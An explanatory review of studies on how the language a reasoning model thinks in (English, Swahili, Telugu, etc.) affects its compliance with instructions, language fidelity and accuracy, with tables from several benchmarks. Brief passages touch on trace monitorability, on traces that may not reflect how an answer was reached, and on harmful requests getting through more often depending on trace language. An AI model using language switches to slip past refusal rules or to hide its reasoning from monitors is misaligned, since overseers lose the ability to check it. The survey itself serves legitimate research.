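# How the language a model reasons in affects its instruction compliance

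## What is a reasoning language, and what counts as compliance?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. It produces the trace and the answer in one stream of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. Special markers open and close the trace, and the answer follows. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use these markers in *ReasonIF* to separate the trace from the answer. Each new token depends on the text before it, so an error or a missed instruction in the trace can carry through to the answer.

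Such an exchange involves three languages: the prompt language, the reasoning language (the language of the trace) and the answer language. These can differ. For example, someone may ask a question in Telugu and get a reply in Telugu while the trace is in English. The models tested in *Language Matters* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tended to reason in English by default. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), a study plan that has no results yet, treats the three as separate interfaces because an apparent effect of language can arise at any of them.

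The reasoning language depends partly on training. Some developers reward a model for keeping its trace in one language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a case study on Japanese, lists Magistral and MAI-Thinking-1 as examples and notes that their developers wanted to stop the models from switching languages partway, rather than to make them reason in a particular language.

An experimenter can also impose a reasoning language, a practice known as language forcing. They can ask for the language in the prompt or use prefill, which means writing the opening words of the trace and having the model continue. In *Beyond Input Understanding*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) start Swahili traces with "Nitaanza kufikiri kwa Kiswahili. Kwanza," ("I will start thinking in Swahili. First,"). Either method can fail, so careful studies also report language fidelity, the share of traces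 that are in the intended language.

### How much text a language has

A lower-resource language is one with comparatively little text available for training. Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues (*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, 2024) read 150 papers that use the label and found little agreement on what qualifies. Massoud and Ahmadi (*ABAQUS*, 2026) counted 1,073 languages that researchers have described with this or a similar term, some with a few hundred speakers and some with over a billion.

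A token count is a cruder measure of a language's resources than a full index, but it does place languages on a scale. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculated the figures below in *The Reliance Hypothesis* by taking the base-10 logarithm of each language's token count in CulturaX, a large public collection of web text.

| Language | log₁₀ of tokens | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English | 12.45 | 2.8 trillion |
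| Spanish | 11.57 | 370 billion |
| Chinese | 11.36 | 230 billion |
| Japanese | 11.03 | 107 billion |
| Arabic | 10.84 | 69 billion |
| Bengali | 9.98 | 9.5 billion |
| Swahili | 7.49 | 31 million |
| Yoruba | 4.63 | 43,000 |

One step on the logarithmic scale is a factor of ten. English and Yoruba are 7.82 steps apart, so the collection holds about 66 million English tokens for every Yoruba token.

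These numbers are a proxy for the text a given model was trained on, which nobody outside the companies can see. They also depend heavily on which collection is counted. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built *CulturaX* by merging two sets of crawled web pages and then discarding about 46% of the documents as noise or duplicates. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AfriqueLLM*, pooled three other collections and found 258 million tokens of Yoruba and 2.92 billion of Swahili, which are some 6,000 times and about 94 times the CulturaX figures. The two teams counted with different tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), but that could explain only a tiny part of the difference. The languages rank in the same order in both counts, but the gaps between them change. Swahili has over 700 times as much text as Yoruba in CulturaX and 11 times as much in the AfriqueLLM collections,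 so it is safer to read the scale as a ranking.

Tokenizers also tend to split words of less common languages into more tokens. A language's token fertility is the number of tokens it needs per word. If a model's trace has a fixed token limit, the model can fit less reasoning into it in a high-fertility language and may reach the limit before it comes to a conclusion.

### Orders about the trace, constraints on the answer, rules about refusal

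Instruction compliance means following instructions that have authority over the model. Authority matters because instructions can conflict. Under the usual instruction hierarchy, a developer's system instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank any text that a tool, such as a web search, returns. A model that ignores a command in a web page is therefore complying.

An instruction may concern the reasoning trace itself. In an October 2025 study, Kwon and colleagues tested six such instructions: reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, write in JSON (a structured data format), use only capitals, and use no commas. They gave six open-weight models the same questions, applying each instruction once to the trace and once to the answer. On average, the models followed 15.6% of the instructions about the trace and 57.3% of those about the answer.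 This shows that traces are generally hard to control with instructions, but the study didn't test lower-resource languages, since it covered only English, French, Arabic, Russian, Chinese, Spanish and Hindi.

People give instructions about traces mostly because they, and increasingly other programs, read traces to check on a model. Faithfulness and monitorability also matter for this purpose. Faithfulness is how far a trace reflects what produced the answer, and studies measure it in different ways. Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can detect or predict the model's behaviour. Both are separate from compliance. For example, a trace can be in flawless Swahili, as instructed, and have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

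Other instructions constrain the answer, for example by setting its length or format, or by requiring or forbidding certain words. The reasoning trace doesn't have to follow them. If a user asks for an answer without commas, the trace can still contain commas.

The remaining type is a standing rule about what to refuse, which usually comes from the developer and which the user may be trying to get around. Tam and colleagues gave four reasoning models 2,000 translated toxic prompts and measured how often harmful requests got through, once with the trace in English and once with it in the language of the prompt. Compliance is harder to score here because a person or a program has to judge whether a reply is harmful.

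### Scoring constraints that a program can check

Most researchers avoid that judgement for constraints on the answer by using verifiable constraints, which a short program can check. The standard test is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 541 English prompts and 25 types of constraint, such as an exact number of bullet points or a list of forbidden words. For each constraint, the checker returns 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

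There are two ways to add up the results. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints that the model met. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it met every constraint. Take four prompts:

| Prompt | Constraints | Met | All met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | no |
| B | 2 | 2 | yes |
| C | 1 | 1 | yes |
| D | 2 | 1 | no |

The model met 6 of 8 constraints, an instruction-level accuracy of 75%. It satisfied 2 of 4 prompts in full, a prompt-level accuracy of 50%. Prompt-level accuracy is the stricter measure, and it gets stricter as prompts include more constraints. For example, a model that meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently, will meet all three constraints in a prompt only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In November 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.57% at the instruction level and 76.89% at the prompt level.

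Those are strict scores, for which the checker tests the answer as written. Zhou and colleagues also define a loose score, for which the checker tries again after deleting asterisks used for bold type, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and accepts the answer if any version passes. Answers that fail the strict test only because of an opening pleasantry can then pass, but so can some that should fail, such as an answer that meets its word limit only after a line is deleted.

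A reasoning model's trace has to be removed before its response is scored. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) did this for Qwen3, Alibaba's open-weight model family, with thinking mode on and off. All the prompts were in English, and the experiment varied the presence of a trace, not its language. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.75% by prompt and 79.38% by instruction with thinking on, and 75.05% and 80.94% with it off. The averages hardly changed, but 11.6% of the prompts switched between pass and fail. The same is likely when comparing two reasoning languages, so it is useful to look at individual prompts as well as totals.

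Checkers designed for one language often work poorly in another. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), a Chinese and English benchmark for models that also read images, restricts rules about capital letters to English and adds rules about characters and punctuation for Chinese. It does this because translated prompts with English-centred checkers gave unsound results for such constraints. A study of reasoning language can avoid the problem by keeping the answer in English.

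### Crossing prompt language with reasoning language

To measure the effect of the trace language, an experimenter has to change it and keep everything else the same. The usual design crosses two prompt languages with two reasoning languages.

| | Trace in English | Trace in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt in English** | English → English | English → Swahili |
| **Prompt in Swahili** | Swahili → English | Swahili → Swahili |

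Comparing results across a row isolates the effect of the trace language, and comparing them down a column isolates the effect of the prompt language. The diagonal comparison, from all-English to all-Swahili, changes both languages at once, so it cannot distinguish a model that misread the question from one that reasoned badly about it.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested mathematics problems in all four combinations of English and non-English prompts and traces, using 11 other languages. On problems of medium difficulty, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 53.6% when the prompt and trace were both in English. It fell to 29.2% when only the prompt was in Swahili or Telugu, and to 2.0% when only the trace was. Testing only the combinations where the prompt and trace languages match would not have shown which change lowered accuracy more.

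The trace effect can differ between the two rows, though, and a mismatch between the prompt and trace languages may be part of the reason. A Swahili trace matches a Swahili prompt, but with an English prompt it is both in a scarcer language and in a different language from the prompt.

The design also has to keep the answer language fixed. Xu and Zhang (2026) did this in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* by keeping the prompts in English, prefilling the trace in one of 15 languages, and then prefilling the start of the answer with an English sentence. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 100 for instruction adherence and general quality together, so the scores only partly measure compliance. Qwen3-8B scored 96.8 with English traces and averaged 95.8 with the others. That loss is small, but the questions were open-ended, and the models officially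 support all the languages tested, which did not include Swahili, Telugu or Yoruba.

The other precaution is to keep the runs in which the model drifts back into English. Dropping them could make the comparison unfair, because the runs that remain may be the easier ones. Zhu and Wang plan to count every run under the language they assigned, whatever language the model used, and to report the drift as a separate result. Medical researchers call this intention-to-treat analysis.

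Even a clean row comparison measures the combined effect of the language and the reasoning steps, because a model that reasons in Swahili may also think of different steps. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes an attempt to separate the two by translating Swahili and Telugu traces into English and giving them back to the model. The model usually answered more accurately from the translations than from the originals. Since the steps were the same, some of the loss in accuracy came from the language itself.

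### A worked example

Suppose a user writes, in English: "Which countries are the Baltic states? Answer in English, in exactly three bullet points, without the word 'Baltic'." The example is invented, but the bullet count and the forbidden word are both IFEval constraint types. An experimenter runs the request once with an English trace and once with a Swahili one. The table shows one answer after the English trace and three possible answers after the Swahili one.

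| Trace | Answer | Correct? | Constraints met | Whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Three bullets: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | yes | 2 of 2 | pass |
| Swahili | The line "The Baltic states are:", then the same three bullets | yes | 1 of 2 | fail |
| Swahili | Three bullets: Estonia, Latvia, Finland | no | 2 of 2 | pass |
| Swahili | Four bullets: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | no | 1 of 2 | fail |

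The answer with the extra opening line is correct but breaks its instructions, while the Finland answer follows its instructions but is wrong. A study that reports only accuracy would count the Finland answer against the Swahili trace and miss the forbidden word, and a study that reports only compliance would do the reverse. Kwon and colleagues therefore score accuracy and compliance separately. In their example, they told DeepSeek-R1 to reason about 10 + 5 in under five words, and it exceeded the limit but correctly answered 15.

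The scoring rules matter even in this small example. Loose scoring would pass the noncompliant answer because it would delete the first line. Including the reasoning trace in the scored text would be worse. An English trace will almost certainly contain the word "Baltic" when the model restates the rule, whereas a Swahili trace may use "Baltiki", which a search for the English word does not catch. The English run would then fail and the Swahili run would pass because of a difference in their traces.

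One request isn't enough to compare the two languages. Suppose the experimenter runs 200, of which 150 pass with either trace, 24 pass only with the English trace, 10 pass only with the Swahili trace and 16 fail with both. Prompt-level accuracy is then 87% for English and 80% for Swahili. The 7-point gap comes from the 34 requests that passed with only one of the traces, so those are the most useful to read.

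Some failures are hard to classify as disobedience or error. Many tests ask for the result on a fixed final line, and when that line is missing, the scorer must infer the answer from the rest of the text, which is known as format fallback. If it infers the wrong answer, a failure to follow the format is recorded as a wrong answer. A trace can also collapse. Zhang and colleagues show a Swahili trace that fell into a loop and never reached a valid answer. Such a run fails any constraint on the answer, although the model may have lost the ability to finish rather than the tendency to follow instructions. On a test of refusals, the same collapse would look like good behaviour, because a model stuck in a loop gives no harmful help. The best protection against these mistakes is to use easy tasks, on which accuracy barely changes with the reasoning language.

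## Do models think in the language they are told to use?

A program can check whether a model reasoned in the requested language, such as Swahili, by running a language detector over the trace. In published tests, the share of traces in the requested language ranges from 0% to 100%. It depends on the model, the difficulty of the question and, most of all, whether the experimenter also writes the opening words of the trace or only gives the instruction.

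### The default is English or Chinese

An instruction about the reasoning language has to override the model's default language. In 2025, Tam and colleagues gave open-weight models questions in several languages, with no instruction about the reasoning trace, and found that the models wrote most traces in one or two languages. The researchers call these languages, mainly English and Chinese, reasoning hubs. Two Alibaba models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, answered in the language of the question but reasoned in English so consistently that the trace and the answer were in different languages in over 90% of cases.

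The default reasoning language also depends on the language of the question. For Japanese and Korean questions, the models generally reasoned in the same language or switched to one with more available text, such as Chinese. They switched to English for Swahili and Telugu questions.

*PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on 500 mathematics problems, each in 18 languages and sorted into four levels of difficulty. Models without a reasoning trace usually responded in the language of the question, while reasoning models often switched to another, especially in the trace.

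Nobody had told these models which language to reason in, so they weren't disobeying. Most models would reason in English anyway, so in the tests below, a model told to reason in English can pass without having followed the instruction.

### What happens with a plain instruction

The simplest way to force a model to reason in a language is to name that language in the prompt. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested this on XReasoning, a benchmark of 370 questions, each in 11 languages, drawn from MGSM (school mathematics), AIME (a hard mathematics competition) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They used six open-weight models. Four were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were smaller models trained on its outputs, and two were from the Skywork-OR1 family. They varied both the language of the question and the language the models were supposed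 to reason in.

On the AIME questions, the models used the requested language in 28% to 49% of traces. They did better on the easier MGSM questions, where the two largest models reached 94% and 83%.

These averages include English and Chinese, so they hide how poor the results were in some other languages. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter distilled model's results on AIME questions in English.

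| Requested reasoning language | Language of the traces |
|---|---|
| Russian | Russian 99.8% |
| Chinese | Chinese 88%, English 1%, other 11% |
| German | English 70%, German 30% |
| Spanish | English 93%, Spanish 7% |
| Japanese | Chinese 89%, Japanese 3%, English 2%, other 6% |
| French | English 100% |

In almost all the failures, the model reasoned in one of the hubs instead. The amount of text in a language can't be the whole explanation, because French and Russian are both high-resource languages, yet when told to use them the model never reasoned in French and almost always reasoned in Russian. The language of the question sometimes mattered. When told to reason in German, the model did so 96% of the time with German questions, compared with 30% with English ones. With French questions, it still reasoned in French only 3% of the time.

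Models mostly comply poorly when told to reason in lower-resource languages. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tested models on translated exam questions, with prompts asking for a trace in the question's language. For Bengali and Yoruba, every model wrote fewer than 20% of its trace sentences in the requested language. In *PolyMath*, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 also struggled to use the question's language when instructed to. Wang and colleagues found that forcing a model to reason in the question's language usually lowered its score, while forcing it to reason in English raised it.

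*Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), by contrast, reports high compliance for most of its models and languages. The exceptions include Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra training on mathematics, which had low compliance in French, Afrikaans and Swahili. It typically wrote a few coherent sentences in the right language and then switched to English. Even with the switch to English, its accuracy was only 5% in Swahili and about 15% in French and Afrikaans.

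A model can fail in at least two ways. It may never start reasoning in the requested language, or it may start and then switch to another. Whether these failures look different can depend on how a study measures language fidelity. If a trace has three Swahili sentences followed by forty English ones, a detector that assigns one label to the whole trace will label it English, while a sentence-level count will include the three Swahili sentences.

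### Harder questions bring English back

A model may also follow the language instruction on easy questions but not on hard ones. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) gave five reasoning models the *PolyMath* problems in eight languages and told them to reason and answer in the language of the problem, so the prompt language and the requested reasoning language changed together. The table shows how DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did on the two easiest levels, school problems ("low") and high-school or university exam problems ("medium").

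| Language | Fidelity, low | Fidelity, medium | Accuracy, low | Accuracy, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9% | 1.6% | 47.5% | 50.9% |
| Swahili | 89.9% | 1.9% | 4.5% | 35.7% |
| Telugu | 99.2% | 11.7% | 22.9% | 41.9% |

Fidelity fell sharply from one difficulty level to the next, yet accuracy rose on the harder problems, probably because the model had gone back to a language it reasons better in. Shafique and Marchisio found similar sharp drops in fidelity for this model in Arabic and French. Fidelity stayed fairly stable in Chinese and fell gradually in Russian, from 97.1% at the easiest level to 86.7% at the hardest.

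This is a problem for comparing reasoning languages. On the medium problems, almost all the traces in a "Swahili" condition that relied on this instruction would be in some other language. Swahili reasoning would also look far more accurate than it is, because the accuracy would come from those traces.

Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, the most accurate of the five models, had no collapse in fidelity because its fidelity was already very low on the easiest problems. None of its traces for Arabic problems were in Arabic at any level, and the results were similar in Bengali, French, Swahili and Telugu. Yet even at the hardest level, its answers were in the right language at least 90% of the time in all eight languages. At that level, each of the five models reasoned in the right language less than 90% of the time in at least five of the eight languages.

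Compressing a model to store each parameter in fewer bits can also change these figures, and many people run open-weight models this way. Three methods of compressing the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to 4 bits per parameter lowered its average fidelity by 4 to 7 points, while the same methods changed OLMo-3-7B-Think's average by between −0.2 and +4.3 points.

Longer traces may also give models more chances to switch to English. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (November 2026) compared Qwen3 models on Swahili school mathematics with thinking mode on and off. With thinking on, the models wrote three to six times as much and were slightly more accurate. Their Swahili fidelity didn't consistently improve, and in several models it fell, probably because the long thinking blocks contained English.

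### Writing the first words for the model

A prefill supplies the model's opening words. Since each new token depends on the text before it, an opening in Swahili makes the model more likely to continue in Swahili.

A very short prefill can set the language a model reasons in. Tam and colleagues took the most common first words from traces each model had written in a given language, such as "Primero" for Spanish and "Kwa" for Swahili. When they used these as prefills with translated toxic prompts, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote more than 97% of their traces in the prompt's language. Without a prefill, both models had reasoned in English almost regardless of the input.

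Qi and colleagues used a whole phrase, "By request, I will start thinking in [language]", translated into the language it names. The table gives their AIME results, averaged over all 11 languages.

| Model | Fidelity, instruction | Fidelity, prefill | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 1.5B | 49.0% | 86.6% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| R1-distilled 7B | 48.5% | 90.7% | 17.4% | 8.3% |
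| R1-distilled 14B | 40.9% | 95.9% | 27.2% | 14.4% |
| R1-distilled 32B | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 27.6% | 84.1% | 31.2% | 17.2% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 32.9% | 95.8% | 44.8% | 29.6% |

Fidelity rose to between 84% and 98%, but every model became less accurate. On the easier MGSM questions, the loss was smaller, and the largest distilled model improved slightly, from 70.2% to 71.7%. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the same tradeoff was most extreme in Yoruba. With a prefill, all the models reasoned in Yoruba almost all the time, but they were much less accurate than with a plain instruction.

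Prefills work better in some languages than in others. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) describes a test of one-word or two-word prefills, such as "D'accord," for French and "Sawa," for Swahili, on a model trained on reasoning in many languages. Every reasoning trace was in the right language for ten languages, but not for Swahili, which the paper describes as low-resource.

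High fidelity under a prefill shows only that the model can continue in a language once someone has started the reasoning for it. The gap between the two fidelity columns suggests that the model often wouldn't follow an instruction to use that language. A prefill is best seen here as a way to create a trace in the right language so that researchers can then test compliance with other instructions.

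### Instruction and prefill together

Some studies use both methods. Zhang and colleagues kept the mathematics problems in English and changed only the reasoning language. In a system message written in the target language, they told the model to always think in that language, and they prefilled a statement that it would. They then removed the formulas from each trace and ran a language detector on the rest, accepting the trace only if the detector found the requested language and no other. The table covers the hardest problems they used, and each figure is based on 125 traces.

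| Requested reasoning language | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 97.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Bengali | 100.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Swahili | 93.6% | 96.8% | 92.8% |
| French | 95.2% | 99.2% | 79.2% |
| Indonesian | 99.2% | 92.8% | 72.8% |
| Malay | 98.4% | 79.2% | 56.8% |

These numbers are much better than those for a plain instruction, and they don't consistently rise with the amount of text in each language. On the largest model, Telugu and Swahili, which Zhang and colleagues class as low-resource, did better than French. The largest model was also less reliable than the smaller ones in French, Indonesian and Malay, so greater size doesn't guarantee better compliance. The scoring accepted Malay and Indonesian for each other, so the low figures can't be the result of language detectors confusing the two, as they often do.

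Part of the pattern may come from the measurement. The three languages with the biggest drops use the Latin alphabet, like English, while Telugu and Bengali have their own scripts. A few English phrases in a Malay trace may be enough to lower a detector's confidence, whereas a trace in Telugu script is easy to identify.

Qwen3-4B's accuracy on medium problems dropped to 2.0% when only the trace was in Swahili or Telugu, even though the model was almost always using the requested language. On these problems, 96.8% of its Swahili traces and all of its Telugu traces were in the right language, so the drop did not come from drifting between languages.

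### How language compares with other orders about the trace

The tests so far cover only one kind of instruction. *ReasonIF*, a benchmark by Kwon and colleagues, allows a comparison with other kinds. Each of its 300 items pairs a question with one of six instructions, such as using a particular language, staying within a word limit or avoiding commas. The questions come from five sources, from school mathematics to AIME and GPQA. The models tested were DeepSeek-R1, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from it, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.5-Air, and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507.

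Compliance averaged 15.6% for traces and 57.3% for answers. Even the best model, Qwen3-235B, followed 25.0% of the instructions about its trace, compared with 78.7% of the same instructions when they applied to its answer. No model wrote its trace in JSON or in capitals, although GPT-OSS-120B managed JSON in 75% of its answers.

Models did better on the language instruction. Every model scored at least 27%, and DeepSeek-R1 got all 52 items right. But 14 of the 52 items ask for English, so a model that ignored the instruction and always reasoned in English would also score 27%. The other items ask for French (11), Arabic (7), Russian (6), Chinese (6), Spanish (5) and Hindi (3). These are mostly high-resource languages, and each has too few items to show much about compliance in that language.

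DeepSeek-R1's perfect score is also hard to reconcile with Qi and colleagues' report that the full 671-billion-parameter model, like the distilled one, reasoned in English when they asked for French. One reason for the difference could be that the instruction in *ReasonIF* names the language and adds that "no other language is allowed", which leaves the model less room to fall back on its default language.

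Kwon and colleagues also found that models followed instructions about the trace less often on sources of questions where their accuracy was lower. The correlation between a model's accuracy and its compliance across the five sources averaged 0.784, out of a maximum of 1. It was positive for every model, though only 0.387 for DeepSeek-R1, and stayed positive after adjusting for the length of the trace. Each correlation is based on only five points, so the exact values are uncertain, but the direction agrees with the collapse that Shafique and Marchisio found on harder problems.

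Two attempts to improve compliance had some success. In one, the experimenters told a model that its trace had broken the instruction and let it try again. This raised average compliance by 16.6 points, but no model reached 45%. Much of the gain came from the word limit, because models tend to write shorter traces on a second attempt.

The other was fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. The team rewrote traces from GPT-OSS-20B to follow the instructions, then trained the model on 238 of them. Its compliance rose from 0.11 to 0.27, and its accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.73. After another 715 examples, compliance rose to 0.44 and accuracy fell to 0.68. So a model can learn to follow more instructions about its trace, though in this experiment the training also made the model less accurate.

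### Do the 2025 results hold for newer models?

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, October 2026) tested eight instructions about the reasoning trace. One was to reason in Spanish. Others included writing in capitals, numbering each sentence and leaving out a given word. Each trace got a score between 0 and 1 for how well it complied.

With the instruction alone, Qwen3-32B averaged 0.078 and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think averaged 0.029. GLM-5.2, a much larger model, averaged 0.50, rising to 0.644 when the prompt included an example of a compliant exchange. On the style instructions, which include the Spanish one, such examples made almost no difference for Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think or Qwen3-14B, whose scores stayed close to zero.

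The study also traced much of the failure to the first word. Qwen3-32B opened its trace with "Okay" with a probability of 99.89% when it had no instruction about the trace, and 99.40% when it had one. OLMo-3.1's opening was nearly as fixed. Opening with "Okay" already breaks an instruction that applies from the first word, such as one to write in capitals. The instructions did make compliant openings more likely, but in the four tasks where this could be measured, their combined probability was still below 0.25%.

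To test this explanation, Van Deventer and colleagues banned "Okay" and "Alright" as the first word and let the model start with anything else. Average compliance rose to 0.254 for Qwen3-32B and 0.225 for OLMo-3.1. Adding a compliant example to the prompt raised the scores further, to 0.490 and 0.374. Prefilling a single compliant token also helped a great deal. This fits the results for prefills in other languages. The models could often write the required kind of trace, but they rarely began one without help.

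A fixed opening is only a partial explanation. Banning and prefilling worked mainly for instructions to add something to the trace or change its style, and prefilling did little for instructions to leave out a word. A fixed opening also can't explain why the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model followed the same language instruction on easy problems but not on harder ones.

The 2025 results still hold for some models but not all. Most of the models in the 2026 tests, including Qwen3, OLMo 3 and the distilled DeepSeek models, came out in 2025, so their poor scores aren't surprising. GLM-5.2 is more recent, and its average of 0.50 is twice the best score in *ReasonIF*. The two benchmarks use different instructions, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the finding that models follow at most a quarter of the instructions about their traces no longer applies to every model. Spanish was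 the only language tested, so it is less clear how well GLM-5.2 would follow an instruction to reason in Swahili or Yoruba.

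## How much reasoning ability is lost in a lower-resource language, and why?

A model that reasons badly in Swahili will break some instructions because it loses track of them. Researchers need to know how much ability the model lost when its trace changed language before they attribute a drop in compliance to disobedience. Most measurements of this loss are on mathematics, and they range from almost no loss to nearly total loss.

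### The size of the loss

In 2025, Tam and colleagues asked models questions in several languages and used prefill to set the reasoning trace to either English or the language of the question. The questions came from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that they translated with Google Translate, and from 32 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with human-verified translations. The table shows accuracy averaged over four open-weight models: QwQ-32B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models.

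| Question language | MATH-500, English trace | MATH-500, trace in question's language | MMLU, English trace | MMLU, trace in question's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.7% | 85.9% | 83.1% | 80.2% |
| Spanish | 88.0% | 72.5% | 83.8% | 78.7% |
| Russian | 86.7% | 81.6% | – | – |
| Japanese | 84.9% | 66.3% | 80.8% | 74.0% |
| Korean | 83.7% | 75.4% | 77.6% | 71.2% |
| Telugu | 70.0% | 46.2% | – | – |
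| Swahili | 57.4% | 25.9% | 48.8% | 35.3% |

Reasoning in Chinese instead of English lowered MATH-500 scores by about 2 points, while reasoning in Swahili lowered them by over 31. The Swahili loss on MMLU was smaller, at about 14 points, but it was more than half of the models' advantage over guessing, which gets 25% on a four-option test.

Even with English traces, Swahili questions scored 30 points below Chinese ones on MATH-500. So there are two losses to explain, one from the language of the question and one from the language of the trace.

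The averages combine models with very different losses. On Swahili questions, QwQ-32B fell from 67.8% with an English trace to 55.6% with a Swahili one, while Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 72.4% to 29.6%. Most of the Spanish loss came from the two distilled models, and QwQ-32B did slightly better with Spanish traces than with English ones.

The loss is smaller on easier problems. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested s1, a family of Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on 1,000 English traces, on the school mathematics benchmark MGSM. The study used an instruction and a prefill together to force the trace into the language of the question, and compared the results with those from English traces. The lower-resource languages were Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai.

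| Model | Higher-resource, English trace | Higher-resource, own-language trace | Lower-resource, English trace | Lower-resource, own-language trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-7B | 86.9% | 84.5% | 53.6% | 44.4% |
| s1-14B | 90.3% | 89.0% | 73.9% | 65.4% |
| s1-32B | 91.2% | 90.5% | 80.8% | 73.4% |

Accuracy fell by at most 2.4 points in the higher-resource languages and by 7 to 9 points in the lower-resource ones. The larger models were more accurate overall, but they lost nearly as much accuracy in the lower-resource languages as the smaller models did.

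The loss is much larger on hard problems. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, from the University of California, Berkeley, tested models on 60 AIME competition problems in nine languages: Chinese, French, Japanese, Afrikaans, Thai, Latvian, Marathi, Telugu and Swahili. The question stayed in the target language, and the reasoning trace was either in English or in that language. Reasoning in the target language instead of English lowered the 32-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model's accuracy by 28.8 points on average. In every language, the model then did no better than the 7-billion-parameter version working entirely in English. In Marathi, Telugu and Swahili, accuracy stayed near zero at every size up to 32 billion parameters.

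A 70-billion-parameter distilled model did better in Swahili, but its score still fell from 55.3% with English traces to 25.3% with Swahili ones. The same model's drop in Japanese, from 55.0% to 6.0%, is less informative because the team marked an answer wrong if less than 90% of the response was in the target language, and only about a quarter of the Japanese responses met that standard. In Swahili, 99.3% did, so almost none of the Swahili drop comes from the scoring rule.

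The Berkeley team also found that traces in the higher- and mid-resource languages were competitive with English ones on MMLU-ProX, a general exam whose questions need shorter traces. The 32-billion-parameter model did better on it when reasoning in Chinese and French than in English. The team's explanation is that models struggle to sustain long reasoning in the target language. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When Qwen3-4B reasoned in Swahili and Telugu about English questions, its average accuracy fell from 62.4% on school problems to 1.2% on the hardest problems.

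The research review in *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) also concludes that forcing a model to reason in a particular language reduces accuracy most when that language is lower-resource. But the models tested in these studies are modest-sized, open-weight and mostly from 2025. The loss in today's strongest models could be much smaller, and these studies can't show by how much.

### Misreading the question

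One explanation is that the model doesn't understand the question before it starts reasoning. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, tested this by varying the question language while the models reasoned mainly in English. In one example, Qwen3-4B read a Swahili word problem about oranges, wrote "This is confusing" in its trace, and then ignored the condition that one orange was bad, which made its answer wrong.

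To measure how often this happens, they took *PolyMath* problems at three levels of difficulty and prefilled the trace with a correct English version of the question, introduced by "I understand the question as". The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy.

| Difficulty | English question | Swahili question | Swahili question, restated in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 96.5% | 29.3% | 88.0% |
| Medium | 74.7% | 45.6% | 67.5% |
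| High | 53.9% | 28.8% | 50.4% |

The restatement recovered most of the loss at every difficulty level. Oddly, the model did worse on the easy Swahili problems than on the medium ones. Easy school problems tend to be short stories, while harder problems rely more on formulas, so the easy ones may have given the model more Swahili to misread.

Kang and colleagues concluded that most of the gap between languages comes from models misunderstanding the question. Across five models and ten languages, mathematics scores had a correlation of 0.951 with how well each model translated the language into English. But the models still reasoned in English, so the conclusion applies to questions asked in Swahili, not to reasoning in Swahili.

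Misreading the question is a weaker explanation for the loss when the question is in English and only the language of the reasoning trace changes. Two of the studies above tested the question's language and the trace's language separately. The s1-14B figures are for Swahili, and the Qwen3-4B figures, repeated here for comparison, are averages for Swahili and Telugu.

| What was in the lower-resource language | s1-14B, school problems | Qwen3-4B, medium problems |
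|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.4% | 53.6% |
| Only the question | 59.6% | 29.2% |
| Only the trace | 84.0% | 2.0% |

The question language did more harm than the trace language for s1-14B, while the reverse was true for Qwen3-4B. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but trace length could plausibly explain the result. Short problems mostly require the model to understand the story, while long ones require it to keep many steps in order.

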